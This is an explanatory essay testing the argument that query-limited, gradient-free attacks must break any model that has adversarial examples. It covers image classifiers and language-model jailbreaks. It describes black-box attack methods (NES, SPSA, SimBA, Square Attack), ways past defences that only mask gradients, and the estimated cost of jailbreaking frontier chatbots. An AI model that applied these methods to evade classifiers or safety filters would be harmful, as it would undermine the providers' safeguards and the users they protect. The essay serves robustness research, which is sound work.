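# Do gradient-free attacks make every model with adversarial examples vulnerable under a fixed query budget?

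## The argument and the terms it uses

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker could make with the changes available to them, and that causes a machine-learning model to give a wrong or forbidden output. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* for images that look unchanged to a person but that a neural network gets wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces attacks of this kind back to 1988 and, for spam filters, to 2004.

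Someone with a copy of the model can often compute an adversarial example directly. Most outsiders have no copy and can only send inputs to a service and read the answers. The service may count their queries, charge for them or block further ones. Some people argue that these restrictions protect the model very little, because if adversarial examples exist, an attacker with a fixed number of queries will find one. Most of the difficulty with this argument lies in what its terms mean.

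### An image and a chatbot

The field's standard illustration of an adversarial example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph that the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence and added a faint pattern that changed the values in the image by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although the two pictures look the same to a person.

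To get the pattern, Goodfellow and colleagues computed the model's gradient, which gives, for every pixel value, how fast the model's error grows as that value rises. They then moved each value up or down by the same tiny amount, whichever increased the error. They explain why this works using a model that multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. Raising each value by ε where its weight is positive, and lowering it by ε where its weight is negative, increases the total by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. Even a tiny ε can change the total a lot when n is large. For a colour image 224 pixels square, n is about 150,000, so an ε of 0.007 moves the total by roughly 1,050 times m. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave linearly enough to be affected in the same way.

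A language model's bad output is text. Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests, such as a request for help with a chemical weapon, and put filters around them. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model give the bad output anyway. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares four leading models by what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The testers found no universal jailbreak (roughly, one that works across a whole class of requests) costing less than an estimated $14,000 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300.

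Whether an image classifier's output is a failure depends on the input. The label "gibbon" is wrong only because the picture shows a panda, so an attacker who swaps in a photograph of a gibbon has achieved nothing. A language model that gives instructions for making a nerve agent has failed whatever the input was.

### What the attacker may change, see and spend

Researchers who study images therefore fix a perturbation limit, written ε. The attacker may change an image x into x′ only if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. The bars stand for a measure of distance, often the largest change to any single pixel value. A typical limit is 8/255, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale of an ordinary image file. An adversarial example within one limit is also within every larger one, so saying that a model "has adversarial examples" means little without a stated ε.

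In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) see no meaningful limit of this kind for jailbreaks. Any text might work, and researchers almost always let the attacker write anything. This makes it easier for a language model to have adversarial examples, but it also complicates saying exactly what having them means.

With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and can compute gradients from them. NIST uses "white-box" more broadly, to mean full knowledge of the system, including its training data. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the answers to queries. A query is one input sent to the model and the answer it returns.

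Some models return more information per query than others. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, give two Google products of the time as examples. Google Cloud Vision returned numerical confidences for its top few labels, whereas Google Photos showed only the labels. An attack that uses the numbers is score-based. An attack that uses only the chosen class, or a yes-or-no answer, is label-only, which NIST calls decision-based.

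A gradient-free attack searches for adversarial examples using only the model's answers to queries, without computing the model's gradient. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a review of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, reserves the term for searches that do not even estimate the gradient. Many attacks do estimate it, by sending slightly different inputs and comparing the scores. The broader sense of the term includes these attacks and is more useful here, because the queries used to estimate a gradient also count against the budget.

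The query budget, written Q, is the total number of queries the attacker can make to the target. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) defines the attacker's task as finding the change δ that makes the model least confident of the correct label, subject to limits on the size of δ and the number of queries. A budget can come from a cap the provider sets, the time each answer takes, or the price of queries. Ilyas and colleagues give the example of a commercial filter for indecent images that cost upwards of $2.40 per thousand queries, so an attack with a million queries cost about $2,400.

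Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate, the share of targets on which an attack succeeds within its budget. Guo and colleagues tried their attack on Google Cloud Vision with 50 images and reached a success rate of about 70% within 5,000 queries. They counted an attack as successful if it removed the service's original top three labels for the image. Whether that result "breaks" the service depends on how many of the images the attacker needed to succeed on, so any claim that a model breaks within Q queries depends on a required success rate, even if it is unstated.

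### The argument

In these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. The model has adversarial examples.
2. Gradient-free attacks find adversarial examples from the model's answers alone.
3. The attacker has Q queries.
4. Therefore the attacker can break the model within Q queries, whatever search the attacker uses.

The opening premise is well supported. Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial example for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. They had white-box access, though, so extending the result to an attacker who sees only the model's answers takes a further argument. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) provides it. Suppose a classifier that reports "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat" is changed to report only "airplane". A tiny change to the picture now leaves the output the same, so the gradient is useless to an attacker. But the model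 still mistakes the same pictures for cats as before, and the defender has merely "given the attacker fewer clues". This property of a defence, making gradients useless to an attacker while the adversarial examples remain, is called gradient masking. OpenAI added that the attacker can train a substitute model, find adversarial examples for it and try them on the original, which is a form of transfer attack.

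Guo and colleagues state the search view most directly. They cite theoretical work suggesting that classifiers in high-dimensional spaces can hardly avoid adversarial examples. If such examples almost always exist, they write, attacking a classifier becomes "a search problem within a small volume around a target image". On a quick reading, this seems to complete the argument, because the volume is small and contains an adversarial example, so the attacker only has to search it.

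Yet a few sentences later the same paper says that attacks which cost too much, or which query limits easily defeat, pose less of a security risk than efficient ones. That would make no sense if the existence of adversarial examples determined how many queries an attack takes. Much of the paper is about reducing that number, because the best attacks still typically needed tens or hundreds of thousands of queries. NIST likewise names reducing the number of queries as the main challenge for black-box attacks. So the people who supplied the argument's premises did not, on the whole, conclude that every model with adversarial examples is vulnerable under a fixed query budget.

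For language models, the evidence that adversarial examples exist comes from tests. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute records vulnerabilities in every system the institute had tested, and a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Davies (2025), from the same institute, reports a gap of about the same size in *State of Jailbreaks*, where the time to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months. All of these models had jailbreaks, so the argument's opening premise, that adversarial examples exist, is equally true of each, but an attacker limited to one hour would have broken some of them and failed on others.

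### What the premises leave out

The conclusion is about a fixed number of queries, Q, but the premises that adversarial examples exist and that gradient-free attacks find them don't specify how many queries an attack needs. The argument therefore also needs a premise about the model's query complexity, which is the smallest number of queries with which some attacker reaches a stated level of success. If that number is at most Q, at least one attacker succeeds within the budget. This still doesn't justify the words "whatever search the attacker uses", because a poor search can need far more queries than the best one. Anyone who finds the argument convincing is probably picturing how the search goes, and that picture includes at least five assumptions.

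One assumption of the argument is that adversarial examples are dense enough to hit. The word "dense" is ambiguous here, because mathematicians use it for something much weaker. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely rare and yet dense in the way that the rational numbers (the fractions) are, so that one lies close to virtually every input. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) illustrates this with a toy classifier that sorts numbers into positive and negative and errs only when the number is rational. There are rational numbers arbitrarily close to any input, so adversarial examples exist for every ε above zero. But a number drawn at random from an interval is irrational with probability 1, so an attacker who draws at random has zero probability of finding one.

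Such an attacker's success depends on the hit rate p, the probability that one try drawn from the attacker's search distribution is an adversarial example. Against the toy classifier, p is zero for random draws and one for an attacker who has guessed the trick and tries only fractions. The hit rate therefore depends on both the search and the model, and knowing that adversarial examples exist is not enough to determine it. Random and deliberate changes also have very different effects on real networks. Szegedy and colleagues trained a small network to read handwritten digits, and it misread 2% of the test images. Random noise raised the error rate to 2.2%, while distortions of about the same size, computed for that network, raised it to 100%.

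The argument also assumes that the attacker can use the model's answers to guide the search. Guo and colleagues' method keeps a small change to the input whenever it lowers the model's confidence in the correct label, so the attacker can see progress long before the label changes. Such a search can find inputs that random sampling would almost never find. But if the model returns only a label, and the label stays "panda" throughout the region the attacker is searching, each answer rules out one input without showing where to look next.

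A search that builds on the target's earlier answers works only if those answers stay true, so the target has to stay fixed. Most experiments use a fixed target without stating the assumption, but Suya and colleagues state that their classification of attacks does not cover targets that change during an attack. Rando and colleagues observe that companies update commercial language models silently and may patch them as new attacks come out.

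The argument assumes that queries are cheap and unlinked, meaning that the provider judges each one by itself, so the five-thousandth near-copy of the same panda raises no more suspicion than the first. Stateful detection is a defence that judges each query in light of earlier ones. Suya and colleagues list rate limits, fees and the wish to avoid suspicion as reasons why real attackers may have few queries available. They also describe the opposite situation, in which the model runs inside an encrypted enclave on the attacker's own hardware, so the attacker cannot read the weights but can query as often as the machine allows.

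Finally, the attacker has to be able to tell when an attempt has worked. With an image service this is usually easy, because the label changes. It is impossible in one case that Suya and colleagues describe, where someone writes malware to get past a victim's scanner and cannot query the scanner beforehand. With language models, an attacker who reads every answer may still be unable to tell. Rando and colleagues note that automated judges often count any reply that is not a refusal as a success, even a harmless one, and that people without expertise have trouble judging whether dangerous-looking instructions would lead to a working design. An attacker who needs the instructions to work but lacks the knowledge to check them cannot be sure which of the Q answers to stop at.

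## What the existence of adversarial examples does and does not imply

The claim "every model with adversarial examples can be broken within Q queries" can mean at least five things, depending on whether Q is fixed in advance and whether the search may depend on the model.

- Every such model falls to some finite number of queries. This is true.
- For any given Q, every such model falls to some search. This is also true, but trivially.
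- One search breaks every such model within Q queries. This is false.
- Every search breaks every such model within Q queries. This is false too.
- The searches people know of break the models people actually train, within budgets they can afford. Only experiments can settle this.

Whether a query limit protects a real service is a question about known search methods and trained models. The existence of adversarial examples proves only the two statements that don't help answer it.

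### Exhaustive search and lucky guesses

A digital image is a finite list of whole numbers, so an attacker who tried every allowed change would in principle find any adversarial example that exists, but there are far too many changes to try. A 32 by 32 colour image, the size used in CIFAR-10 (a standard collection of small photographs), has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, the attacker can leave each value alone or move it up or down by as many as eight steps. That gives 17 options per value and 17^3072 variants in all, or about 10^3780. A machine that had sent a billion billion queries every second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10^36 of them. Text has the same problem, since twenty tokens (word pieces) from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form 10^100 different prompts.

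If a model has an adversarial example x′, it is trivially true that some search breaks the model within Q queries, because the search "send x′" needs only one. But nobody can pick out that search without already knowing x′.

The query complexity of attacking a single, fully specified model is never more than one, because some attacker has an adversarial example for it built in. The measure is informative only if the attacker faces a range of possible models and doesn't know which one is the target. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) builds this uncertainty into its definition. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task and the learning algorithm, but not the training examples. The query complexity is the smallest number of queries with which some such attacker can cause at least half the errors that full knowledge of the model would allow,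 with probability 0.99 over the choice of training examples. Głuch and Urbanke note that the definition would be trivial if the attacker also knew the training examples and training involved no randomness, because the attacker could then rerun the training and would need no queries.

### One adversarial example among n candidates

To see why no single search works against every model, suppose an image has n allowed variants and the model gets exactly one of them wrong, chosen uniformly at random. The attacker knows this setup, and each query reveals only whether the queried variant is the wrong one.

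Until the attacker hits the hidden variant, every answer is "no". An attacker who follows fixed rules will therefore work through the same list of variants in the same order, wherever the hidden one is. A list of Q different variants contains it with probability Q/n. An attacker who makes random choices is just picking at random among such lists, so the average is still at most Q/n. (A final guess that the attacker doesn't check would raise it to (Q + 1)/n.)

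So for any search, there is at least one position of the hidden variant where the search succeeds with probability at most Q/n. If n is a thousand times Q, that probability is at most 0.1%. For the small colour image, which has 10^3780 variants, a search with a million queries succeeds with probability at most 10^-3774 at such a position. Yet each of the n models has an adversarial example within the same perturbation limit, and the attacker knows that it exists.

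The example is contrived, since trained networks rarely have exactly one adversarial example near an image. Cryptographic tools can build less artificial models with the same difficulty. Głuch and Urbanke prove a weaker result for an ordinary learning method, 1-nearest-neighbour, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. In their task, the two classes are parallel line segments that get longer as the number of training examples grows. The method makes mistakes where training examples happen to be sparse, and finding one such gap gives an attacker little information about gaps further along. They prove that an attacker needs a number of queries at least proportional to the number of training examples to reliably cause a certain share of the errors possible with full knowledge. They show that such a share exists below 100% but don't give its value. So for any fixed Q,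 no attacker can reliably reach that share on a large enough version of this task.

The claim that every search succeeds is even easier to refute, because an attacker could use the whole budget sending the unchanged image Q times. Sensible searches can fail too. Guo and colleagues tested two versions of their attack on a thousand photographs, with the wrong label chosen in advance. One version changed single pixel values and the other added smooth wave patterns. The wave version needed fewer queries on the median image (4,854 against 7,038), but on about 2.5% of the images it still hadn't succeeded after 60,000. The pixel version succeeded on all of them, so the images on which the wave version failed did have adversarial examples.

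### How many random tries are enough

Real models mostly fall somewhere between one hidden adversarial example and adversarial examples everywhere. For an attacker who guesses at random, what matters is the hit rate p. If the attacker draws every try independently from the same distribution, one try misses with probability 1 − p, and Q tries all miss with probability (1 − p)^Q. The attacker therefore succeeds with probability

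1 − (1 − p)^Q.

To keep the probability of failure down to δ, the attacker needs (1 − p)^Q ≤ δ. Taking logarithms gives Q ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − p)). When p is small, −ln(1 − p) is almost equal to p, so the requirement is roughly

Q ≈ ln(1/δ) / p.

For a 95% chance of success, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the attacker needs about 3/p tries. The table applies this to three hit rates. The last column uses the price Google charged when Guo and colleagues ran their tests, $1.50 per thousand images.

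| Hit rate p | Success within 10,000 tries | Tries for 95% success | Cost of those tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 99.995% | about 3,000 | $4.50 |
| 10^-6 | about 1% | about 3 million | $4,500 |
| 2^-64 | about 5 × 10^-16 | about 5.5 × 10^19 | about $83 quadrillion |

All three rows describe models with adversarial examples. An example of the last row is a hypothetical chatbot that refuses a request unless the prompt contains one particular random 64-bit code. An attacker who guesses codes has a hit rate of 2^-64. At a million guesses a second, the attacker would need about 1.8 million years for a 95% chance of success.

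The formula assumes that p is the same on every try. In practice, p differs between targets, and a search that uses the results of earlier tries can raise it.

### Why high dimensions bring errors close

Guo and colleagues based their picture of a "small volume" to search on theorems showing that adversarial examples are hard to avoid. Those theorems are mostly about distance, so they generally don't put a lower limit on the hit rate, which can be tiny even when the distance is short.

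Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, study a task simple enough to analyse exactly. The model must tell which of two concentric spheres in n dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, an input point lies on. They prove that if any model misclassifies a small fixed share of the inner sphere, a typical point on that sphere is close to a misclassified one.

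Even if a model gets only 1% of a high-dimensional sphere wrong, most points are close to an error, because nearly all of the sphere's surface is near the equator, whichever direction one calls north. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so the standard deviation of each coordinate is 1/√n, or about 0.045 when n is 500. The errors are furthest from the other points, on average, when they all sit in a cap around one pole. But a cap that covers 1% of the surface extends to within 2.33 standard deviations of the equator, a height of only 0.10 above it, so even then the errors are close to most of the sphere.

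If a model gets a share μ of the sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For n = 500, this bound is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1%, 0.21 for one in a million and 0.41 for 10^-20. Two random points on the sphere are typically 1.4 apart, so even 0.41 is fairly short.

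An attacker who draws random points from the sphere, however, hits an error with probability μ and needs 1/μ draws on average. Reducing the error rate from 1% to 10^-20 makes the nearest error four times as far away and raises the average number of draws from 100 to 10^20. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with an estimated error rate of about 10^-20, and it still had adversarial examples. Another of their networks made no mistakes on 20 million random points, yet a white-box search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. Adversarial examples can therefore be close to almost every input and still be practically impossible to find by random sampling.

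### What the other theorems assume

The sphere theorem needs the model to make some mistakes on ordinary inputs. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, drop that condition and cover models that never make any. They assume instead that each class is spread out, so that its probability density never goes above some value U, and they look at a class to which the model assigns at most half of the space. For inputs whose values lie between 0 and 1, the result, in the form that Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, give it, is that a random member of the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within straight-line distance ε, with probability at least

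1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

If a class is spread evenly over the space of possible images, its maximum density U is 1. With ε = 1, a random image from the class then has at least a 99.3% chance of being misclassified or of having an adversarial example within Euclidean distance 1, provided the classifier assigns that class to at most half of the space. A distance of 1 is small for an image with 3,072 values, because opposite corners of the space are about 55 apart.

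The result is much weaker under the limit that image researchers use most, which caps the change to each pixel value separately. Shafahi and colleagues get the same formula for that case, but only values of ε well below 1 are of interest there. At ε = 8/255, the formula gives a probability of at least −4, which is uninformative. Their sharper version helps when the class occupies a small part of the space, and they show that the weakness is mostly real and not a defect of their proof.

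In *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) summarise a more general theorem about errors that they proved with Diochnos. In a wide family of high-dimensional spaces, if a model has a non-negligible error rate, then almost every input has an error within a distance of about √n, on a scale where the largest possible distance is about n. The family includes spheres, cubes and the bell-curve distribution. These spaces all have concentration of measure, meaning that almost all of the probability lies close to any set that isn't too small. The theorem doesn't depend on how the model works, and the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise presents the sphere result as a statement about measure concentration that holds for any classifier architecture.

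Photographs probably do not satisfy these assumptions. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) gives an example on a sphere where a classifier becomes quite robust once both classes occupy small regions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested real images by shrinking the same high-resolution photographs to several sizes. As the number of pixels increased, each class took up an exponentially smaller share of the space. The density limit U therefore grows exponentially, and the guarantee can become vacuous. Yet with more pixels, their attacks needed a smaller average change per pixel to reach the same success rate. They leave open whether this comes from the geometry of the data or from how neural networks are built.

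So the theorems don't fully explain why image classifiers have adversarial examples, although experiments clearly show that they do. This uncertainty matters less for query budgets, because even where every assumption holds, the theorems prove only that an adversarial example lies within a certain distance and give no method for finding it. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody call such results "existential", and Shafahi and colleagues write that computational hardness could prevent attacks in practice even if adversarial examples exist.

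### Close to every input and rarely hit

One might object that the attacker should draw tries from near the image and not from the whole space. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, work out what that achieves. Suppose the boundary between two labels is flat near the image and passes at distance ε from it. The attacker draws points uniformly from a ball of radius r around the image, with r at least ε. The probability that a point lands across the boundary is at most

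½ (1 − ε²/r²)^(n/2).

For the small colour image, n is 3,072. If r is twice ε, the hit rate is below 10^-192. Even if the attacker may make changes ten times as long as the shortest one that works, the hit rate is only about one in ten million. Almost all random directions run nearly parallel to the boundary, so moving further along one barely brings the image closer to it.

Sutton and colleagues also tried this on trained networks. For each image, they used a gradient-based attack to find a small adversarial change, then made 2,000 random changes of up to a set multiple of its length. On networks that distinguished pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, the gradient-based attack succeeded on about 90% of test images. Random changes of up to twice the adversarial length fooled the network at least once for 0.17% of those images. This share rose to 2.6% at five times the length and 41% at ten times.

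These rates are far higher than a flat boundary would allow. Real boundaries are presumably curved, and the gradient-based attack may not have found the shortest change. But on two standard networks for the larger ImageNet photographs, random changes up to ten times as long succeeded on only 2.5% and 1.4% of the images where the gradient-based attack had worked, which were 94% and 97% of the total. By the formula for random tries, an image with a hit rate of 0.15% would be misclassified at least once in 2,000 tries 95% of the time. Most of these images therefore probably had a lower hit rate, even with changes far longer than necessary.

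Sutton and colleagues describe one case where random search works. If typical inputs get closer to the boundary as the number of dimensions grows, the hit rate can stay above a fixed value. Such a model would be sensitive to ordinary noise, and its developers would probably notice.

### When existence does give an efficient attack

In at least one setting, the existence of errors implies that an attacker can find them efficiently. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody proved this in 2018, and Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, improved the distance to within a constant factor of the best possible. The attack is label-only and uses no gradients.

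The result assumes that the n values in each input are independent of one another (a product distribution). Distance is the number of values the attacker changes, however large each change is. The attacker can draw fresh random inputs and check whether the model gets any given input wrong, which requires access to the true answers as well as the model's.

The attacker goes through the input's values from first to last. At each one, the attacker estimates the chance that the input would end up as an error if all the later values were redrawn, by querying many random endings and counting the errors. If some new choice for the current value would raise that chance by at least a certain factor, the attacker makes the change. If the existing value would lower the chance by that factor, the attacker replaces it. Otherwise the value stays. After the last value, nothing is left to draw, so the chance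 must be 0 or 1, and with exact estimates it never reaches 0 under these rules. Few changes are needed because each one multiplies the chance by at least the chosen factor, and the chance can't exceed 1.

The 2019 improvement is large at realistic input sizes. For an input of 3,072 values and a model with a 1% error rate, Etesami and colleagues' bound on the average number of changes is about 168. The 2018 bound for reaching 95% success is about 21,000 changes, which is more than the number of values in the input.

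This doesn't contradict the proof with the hidden variant, because the number of queries grows as the error rate shrinks. The attack is efficient in that its running time is polynomial in n and 1/(error rate). A sample of random endings will contain some errors if they make up 1% of inputs, but if there is only one error among 10^3780 inputs, the attacker will never see it and so has nothing to learn from.

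A polynomial number of queries can also be too large for a fixed budget. If each of 3,072 values has 256 possible settings and the attacker tests each setting with only 100 random endings, the attack takes about 79 million queries. The parameters used in the proof require far more, so the theorem gives no guarantee for an attacker with a budget of 10,000 queries.

The guarantee can also be weaker under other measures of distance. For bell-curve inputs and straight-line distance, almost every input has an error within a distance that doesn't grow with n. But the algorithm from Etesami and colleagues is only guaranteed to find one within a distance that grows roughly as the fourth root of n. If an attacker is limited to the shorter distance, an adversarial example almost always exists, but this theorem doesn't guarantee that the attacker can find it.

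The attack also has to send queries well outside the perturbation limit. Etesami and colleagues show that this is unavoidable for an attack that must work on any set of errors of a given size. They consider inputs of n random bits and models that get half of all inputs wrong. An attacker who only queries inputs close to the starting point can't reliably find a nearby error with a polynomial number of queries. As in the hidden-variant proof, every answer inside the limit is "no" before the first success, so the attacker could have chosen every query in advance. Random endings far from the starting point return a mixture of yes and no, and the attacker can tell from the proportions which values matter.

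Photographs are far from meeting the independence condition, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. If an attacker replaced the rest of a photograph with independently drawn pixels, the result would be noise with no true label, so a classifier couldn't mislabel it. Etesami and colleagues say their attacks don't rule out robust classifiers for images or voice.

For models trained in practice, neither the existence theorems nor their algorithmic versions determine how many queries an attacker needs, so the number has to be measured by running attacks. Guo and colleagues' search, which follows the model's confidence scores, needed a median of 944 queries to produce any wrong label on ImageNet photographs, or 582 when it used the wave patterns. By comparison, 2,000 of Sutton and colleagues' random changes fooled a network on at most a few per cent of photographs. The comparison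 is rough because the two studies set different limits on the size of the change.

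## How gradient-free attacks search and what they need from the model

Guo and colleagues' search beats blind guessing because the model returns a confidence score with each answer, so the attacker can tell whether a change has helped. Other gradient-free attacks guide their searches differently, but all of them depend on some property of the model. An attack can fail on a model that lacks the property it needs, even if that model has plenty of adversarial examples.

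### What the attacks of 2018 established

Gradient-free attacks gained much of their reputation in 2018, when researchers found that many published defences had only made gradients useless. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) tested five defences for image classifiers. One compressed each image as a JPEG file before classifying it. The compression step has no usable gradient, so the defence's designers had tested it with adversarial examples computed on the undefended model. When Uesato and colleagues repeated this kind of test on ImageNet photographs, with a perturbation limit of 2/255, the defended model classified 15% correctly, compared with 0% for the undefended model. They then ran a gradient-free attack on the whole system, including the compression step, and accuracy fell to 0%.

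The same attack cut the accuracy of PixelDefend, a defence that adjusts each image to look more like the training data, from 75% to 10% on CIFAR-10. Gradient-based attacks on the complete system, which the original tests had not included, cut the accuracy of two other defences to about 1% or less, from 75% for a denoiser and 36% for a random resizing step.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking that follows from the design of the defence. Some used operations without a gradient, some added randomness, and some ran such long computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Their attacks had white-box access and used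 approximate gradients, so they were not gradient-free. For example, when a defence cleaned up an image but barely changed it, they computed the gradient as if the cleaning step had changed nothing.

A designer can make a model's gradient useless to an attacker everywhere without changing any of the labels the model predicts, as in OpenAI's airplane example, so adversarial examples may still exist when a gradient-based attack fails.

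Uesato and colleagues define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the gap between the damage the best possible attack could do and the damage that attack does. A model can therefore be obscure to one attack but not to another. The JPEG defence was obscure to gradient-based attacks, but its scores still changed when the image changed by more than a tiny amount, and the gradient-free attack measured those changes. It would have had nothing to measure if the model had returned only a label that stayed the same for every nearby image.

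The 2018 results are therefore no evidence about models whose outputs give the attacker no guidance, and they provide little evidence about small query budgets. Uesato and colleagues chose their settings for reliability. They used a batch of 8,192 for each step and up to 100 steps, so an attack that used every step took at least 819,000 evaluations of the model per image. Many attacks finished in fewer than ten steps, but even one step used more queries than many budgets in this field allow.

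### Measuring one value at a time

The simplest gradient-free method measures the slope of the score separately for each input value. It works perfectly on a linear model. Suppose a classifier with d input values returns the exact score

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

and labels the image "panda" whenever the score is positive. The attacker doesn't know the weights w or the constant b. One query gives s(x) for the original photograph. The attacker then raises the first value by h, leaves the rest alone and queries again. The score changes by h·w₁, so dividing the change by h gives w₁. Repeating this for every value takes d + 1 queries in total and recovers all the weights, and b follows by subtraction. For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072 and the attacker needs 3,073 queries. Without further knowledge, fewer can't recover the whole model, because it has d + 1 unknown numbers and each answer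 gives one equation.

The attacker can now do everything that an attacker with white-box access could. Moving each value by ε against the sign of its weight lowers the score by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), the largest drop the perturbation limit allows. If this drop is more than s(x), the result is an adversarial example, and if it is less, none exists. So when a linear model returns exact scores and an adversarial example exists, the attacker can find one with any budget above about 3,073 queries.

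An attacker who knows something about the weights needs fewer queries. If the weights are constant within blocks of 4 by 4 pixels in each colour channel, there are only 8 × 8 × 3 = 192 different weights to find. The attacker can raise a whole block at a time and finish in 193 queries. More generally, if the weights lie in a k-dimensional space that the attacker knows, k + 1 queries are enough.

A larger perturbation limit also reduces the number of queries needed, because the attacker doesn't have to find the best direction. Suppose the attacker measures the slope along q random perpendicular directions and moves along the combination that lowers the score fastest. On average, q directions capture a share q/d of the squared length of w. If the shortest change that works has length ρ, the attacker therefore needs a change of length about ρ√(d/q). With q = 50 and d = 3,072, that is about 8ρ.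 So if the limit is 10ρ, 51 queries are usually enough to construct an adversarial example. Fewer than one in ten million random changes of the maximum allowed length would succeed.

A smooth score is nearly linear over short distances, even though real networks aren't linear. If the slope changes by at most L per unit of distance, a measurement with step h estimates each slope to within Lh/2. The attacker can measure the slopes, take a small step, and measure again, but every step takes d + 1 queries. Ilyas and colleagues estimated that earlier attacks, which either measured slopes this way or trained a substitute model, needed around a million queries or more per ImageNet photograph when the attacker chose the wrong label in advance.

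Rounding can make the method fail even on a linear model. Suppose the best change within ε would lower the model's confidence by 0.5, with all 3,072 values contributing equally. Changing one value by ε then lowers it by about 0.00016. If the service rounds confidences to two decimal places, nearly every measured change is zero. Larger steps would help only if the score stayed linear over that distance.

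### Estimating the slope from random directions

An attacker can also change all the values at once. Ilyas and colleagues used a technique called natural evolution strategies (NES). The attacker draws n random vectors u₁, …, u_n, whose entries are independent draws from the standard bell curve, and queries the model twice for each, at x + σu and x − σu, where σ is a small step. Writing F for the score the attacker wants to raise, such as the confidence in a chosen wrong label, the estimate of the gradient is

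ĝ = (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ.

The estimate ĝ weights each direction in proportion to how much it helped. If F is linear with weights w, the difference in brackets is 2σ(w·uᵢ), so ĝ is the average of (w·uᵢ)uᵢ. The expected value of this average is w, because the entries of uᵢ are independent and have variance 1. The attacker moves each pixel value slightly in the direction of the sign of ĝ, trims the result to within ε of the original, and repeats the process. A budget of Q queries allows Q/(2n) such steps.

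Uesato and colleagues used a similar method, SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), in which every entry of the random vector is +1 or −1. They compared it with NES and with a method that measures one value at a time by attacking ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet photographs. With a batch size of 256 and up to 300 steps, SPSA and NES cut accuracy from 75% to about 30%, while the one-at-a-time method left it at 72%. With a batch size of 8,192, accuracy fell to 0% under SPSA and NES and to 10% under the one-at-a-time method. A photograph for this network has about 150,000 values, so 256 single-value measurements cover fewer than one in 500 of them.

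Random directions also work when the score is rounded. When the attacker changes all 3,072 values by ε with random signs, their small effects partly cancel but still typically shift the confidence by 0.009. The two queries in a pair then differ by about 0.018, which is often visible at two decimal places. This helps explain how SPSA could break the JPEG defence. The estimate reflects how the score changes over a distance of about σ, so steps and ripples much smaller than that have little effect on it.

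The attacker does need some slope at that scale. Suppose a classifier returns "panda, 99%" for every image within ε of the photograph, except in one small pocket where it returns "gibbon". Unless a query lands in the pocket, every difference in brackets is zero and so is ĝ, which leaves the attacker guessing blindly.

### Keeping the changes that help

In a third family of attacks, the attacker tries random changes and keeps only those that improve the score, without estimating a gradient. SimBA, by Guo and colleagues, first adds a small step in a random direction and, if that doesn't lower the confidence in the right label, tries subtracting it. On a linear model, one of the two always helps (unless the slope is exactly zero), so a step should take 1.5 queries on average. They measured between 1.4 and 1.5 on real networks. The directions are all at right angles to each other and the attacker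 never uses one twice, so after T steps the total change is at most √T times the length of one step.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) designed the proposals in *Square Attack* to suit the way neural networks process images. The attacker first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifting every colour channel up or down by the full ε. Each later query recolours one square at a random position, again by plus or minus ε in each channel. The attacker keeps the square if it shrinks the gap between the right label's score and the highest other score. The first squares cover 5% of the image, and later ones are smaller.

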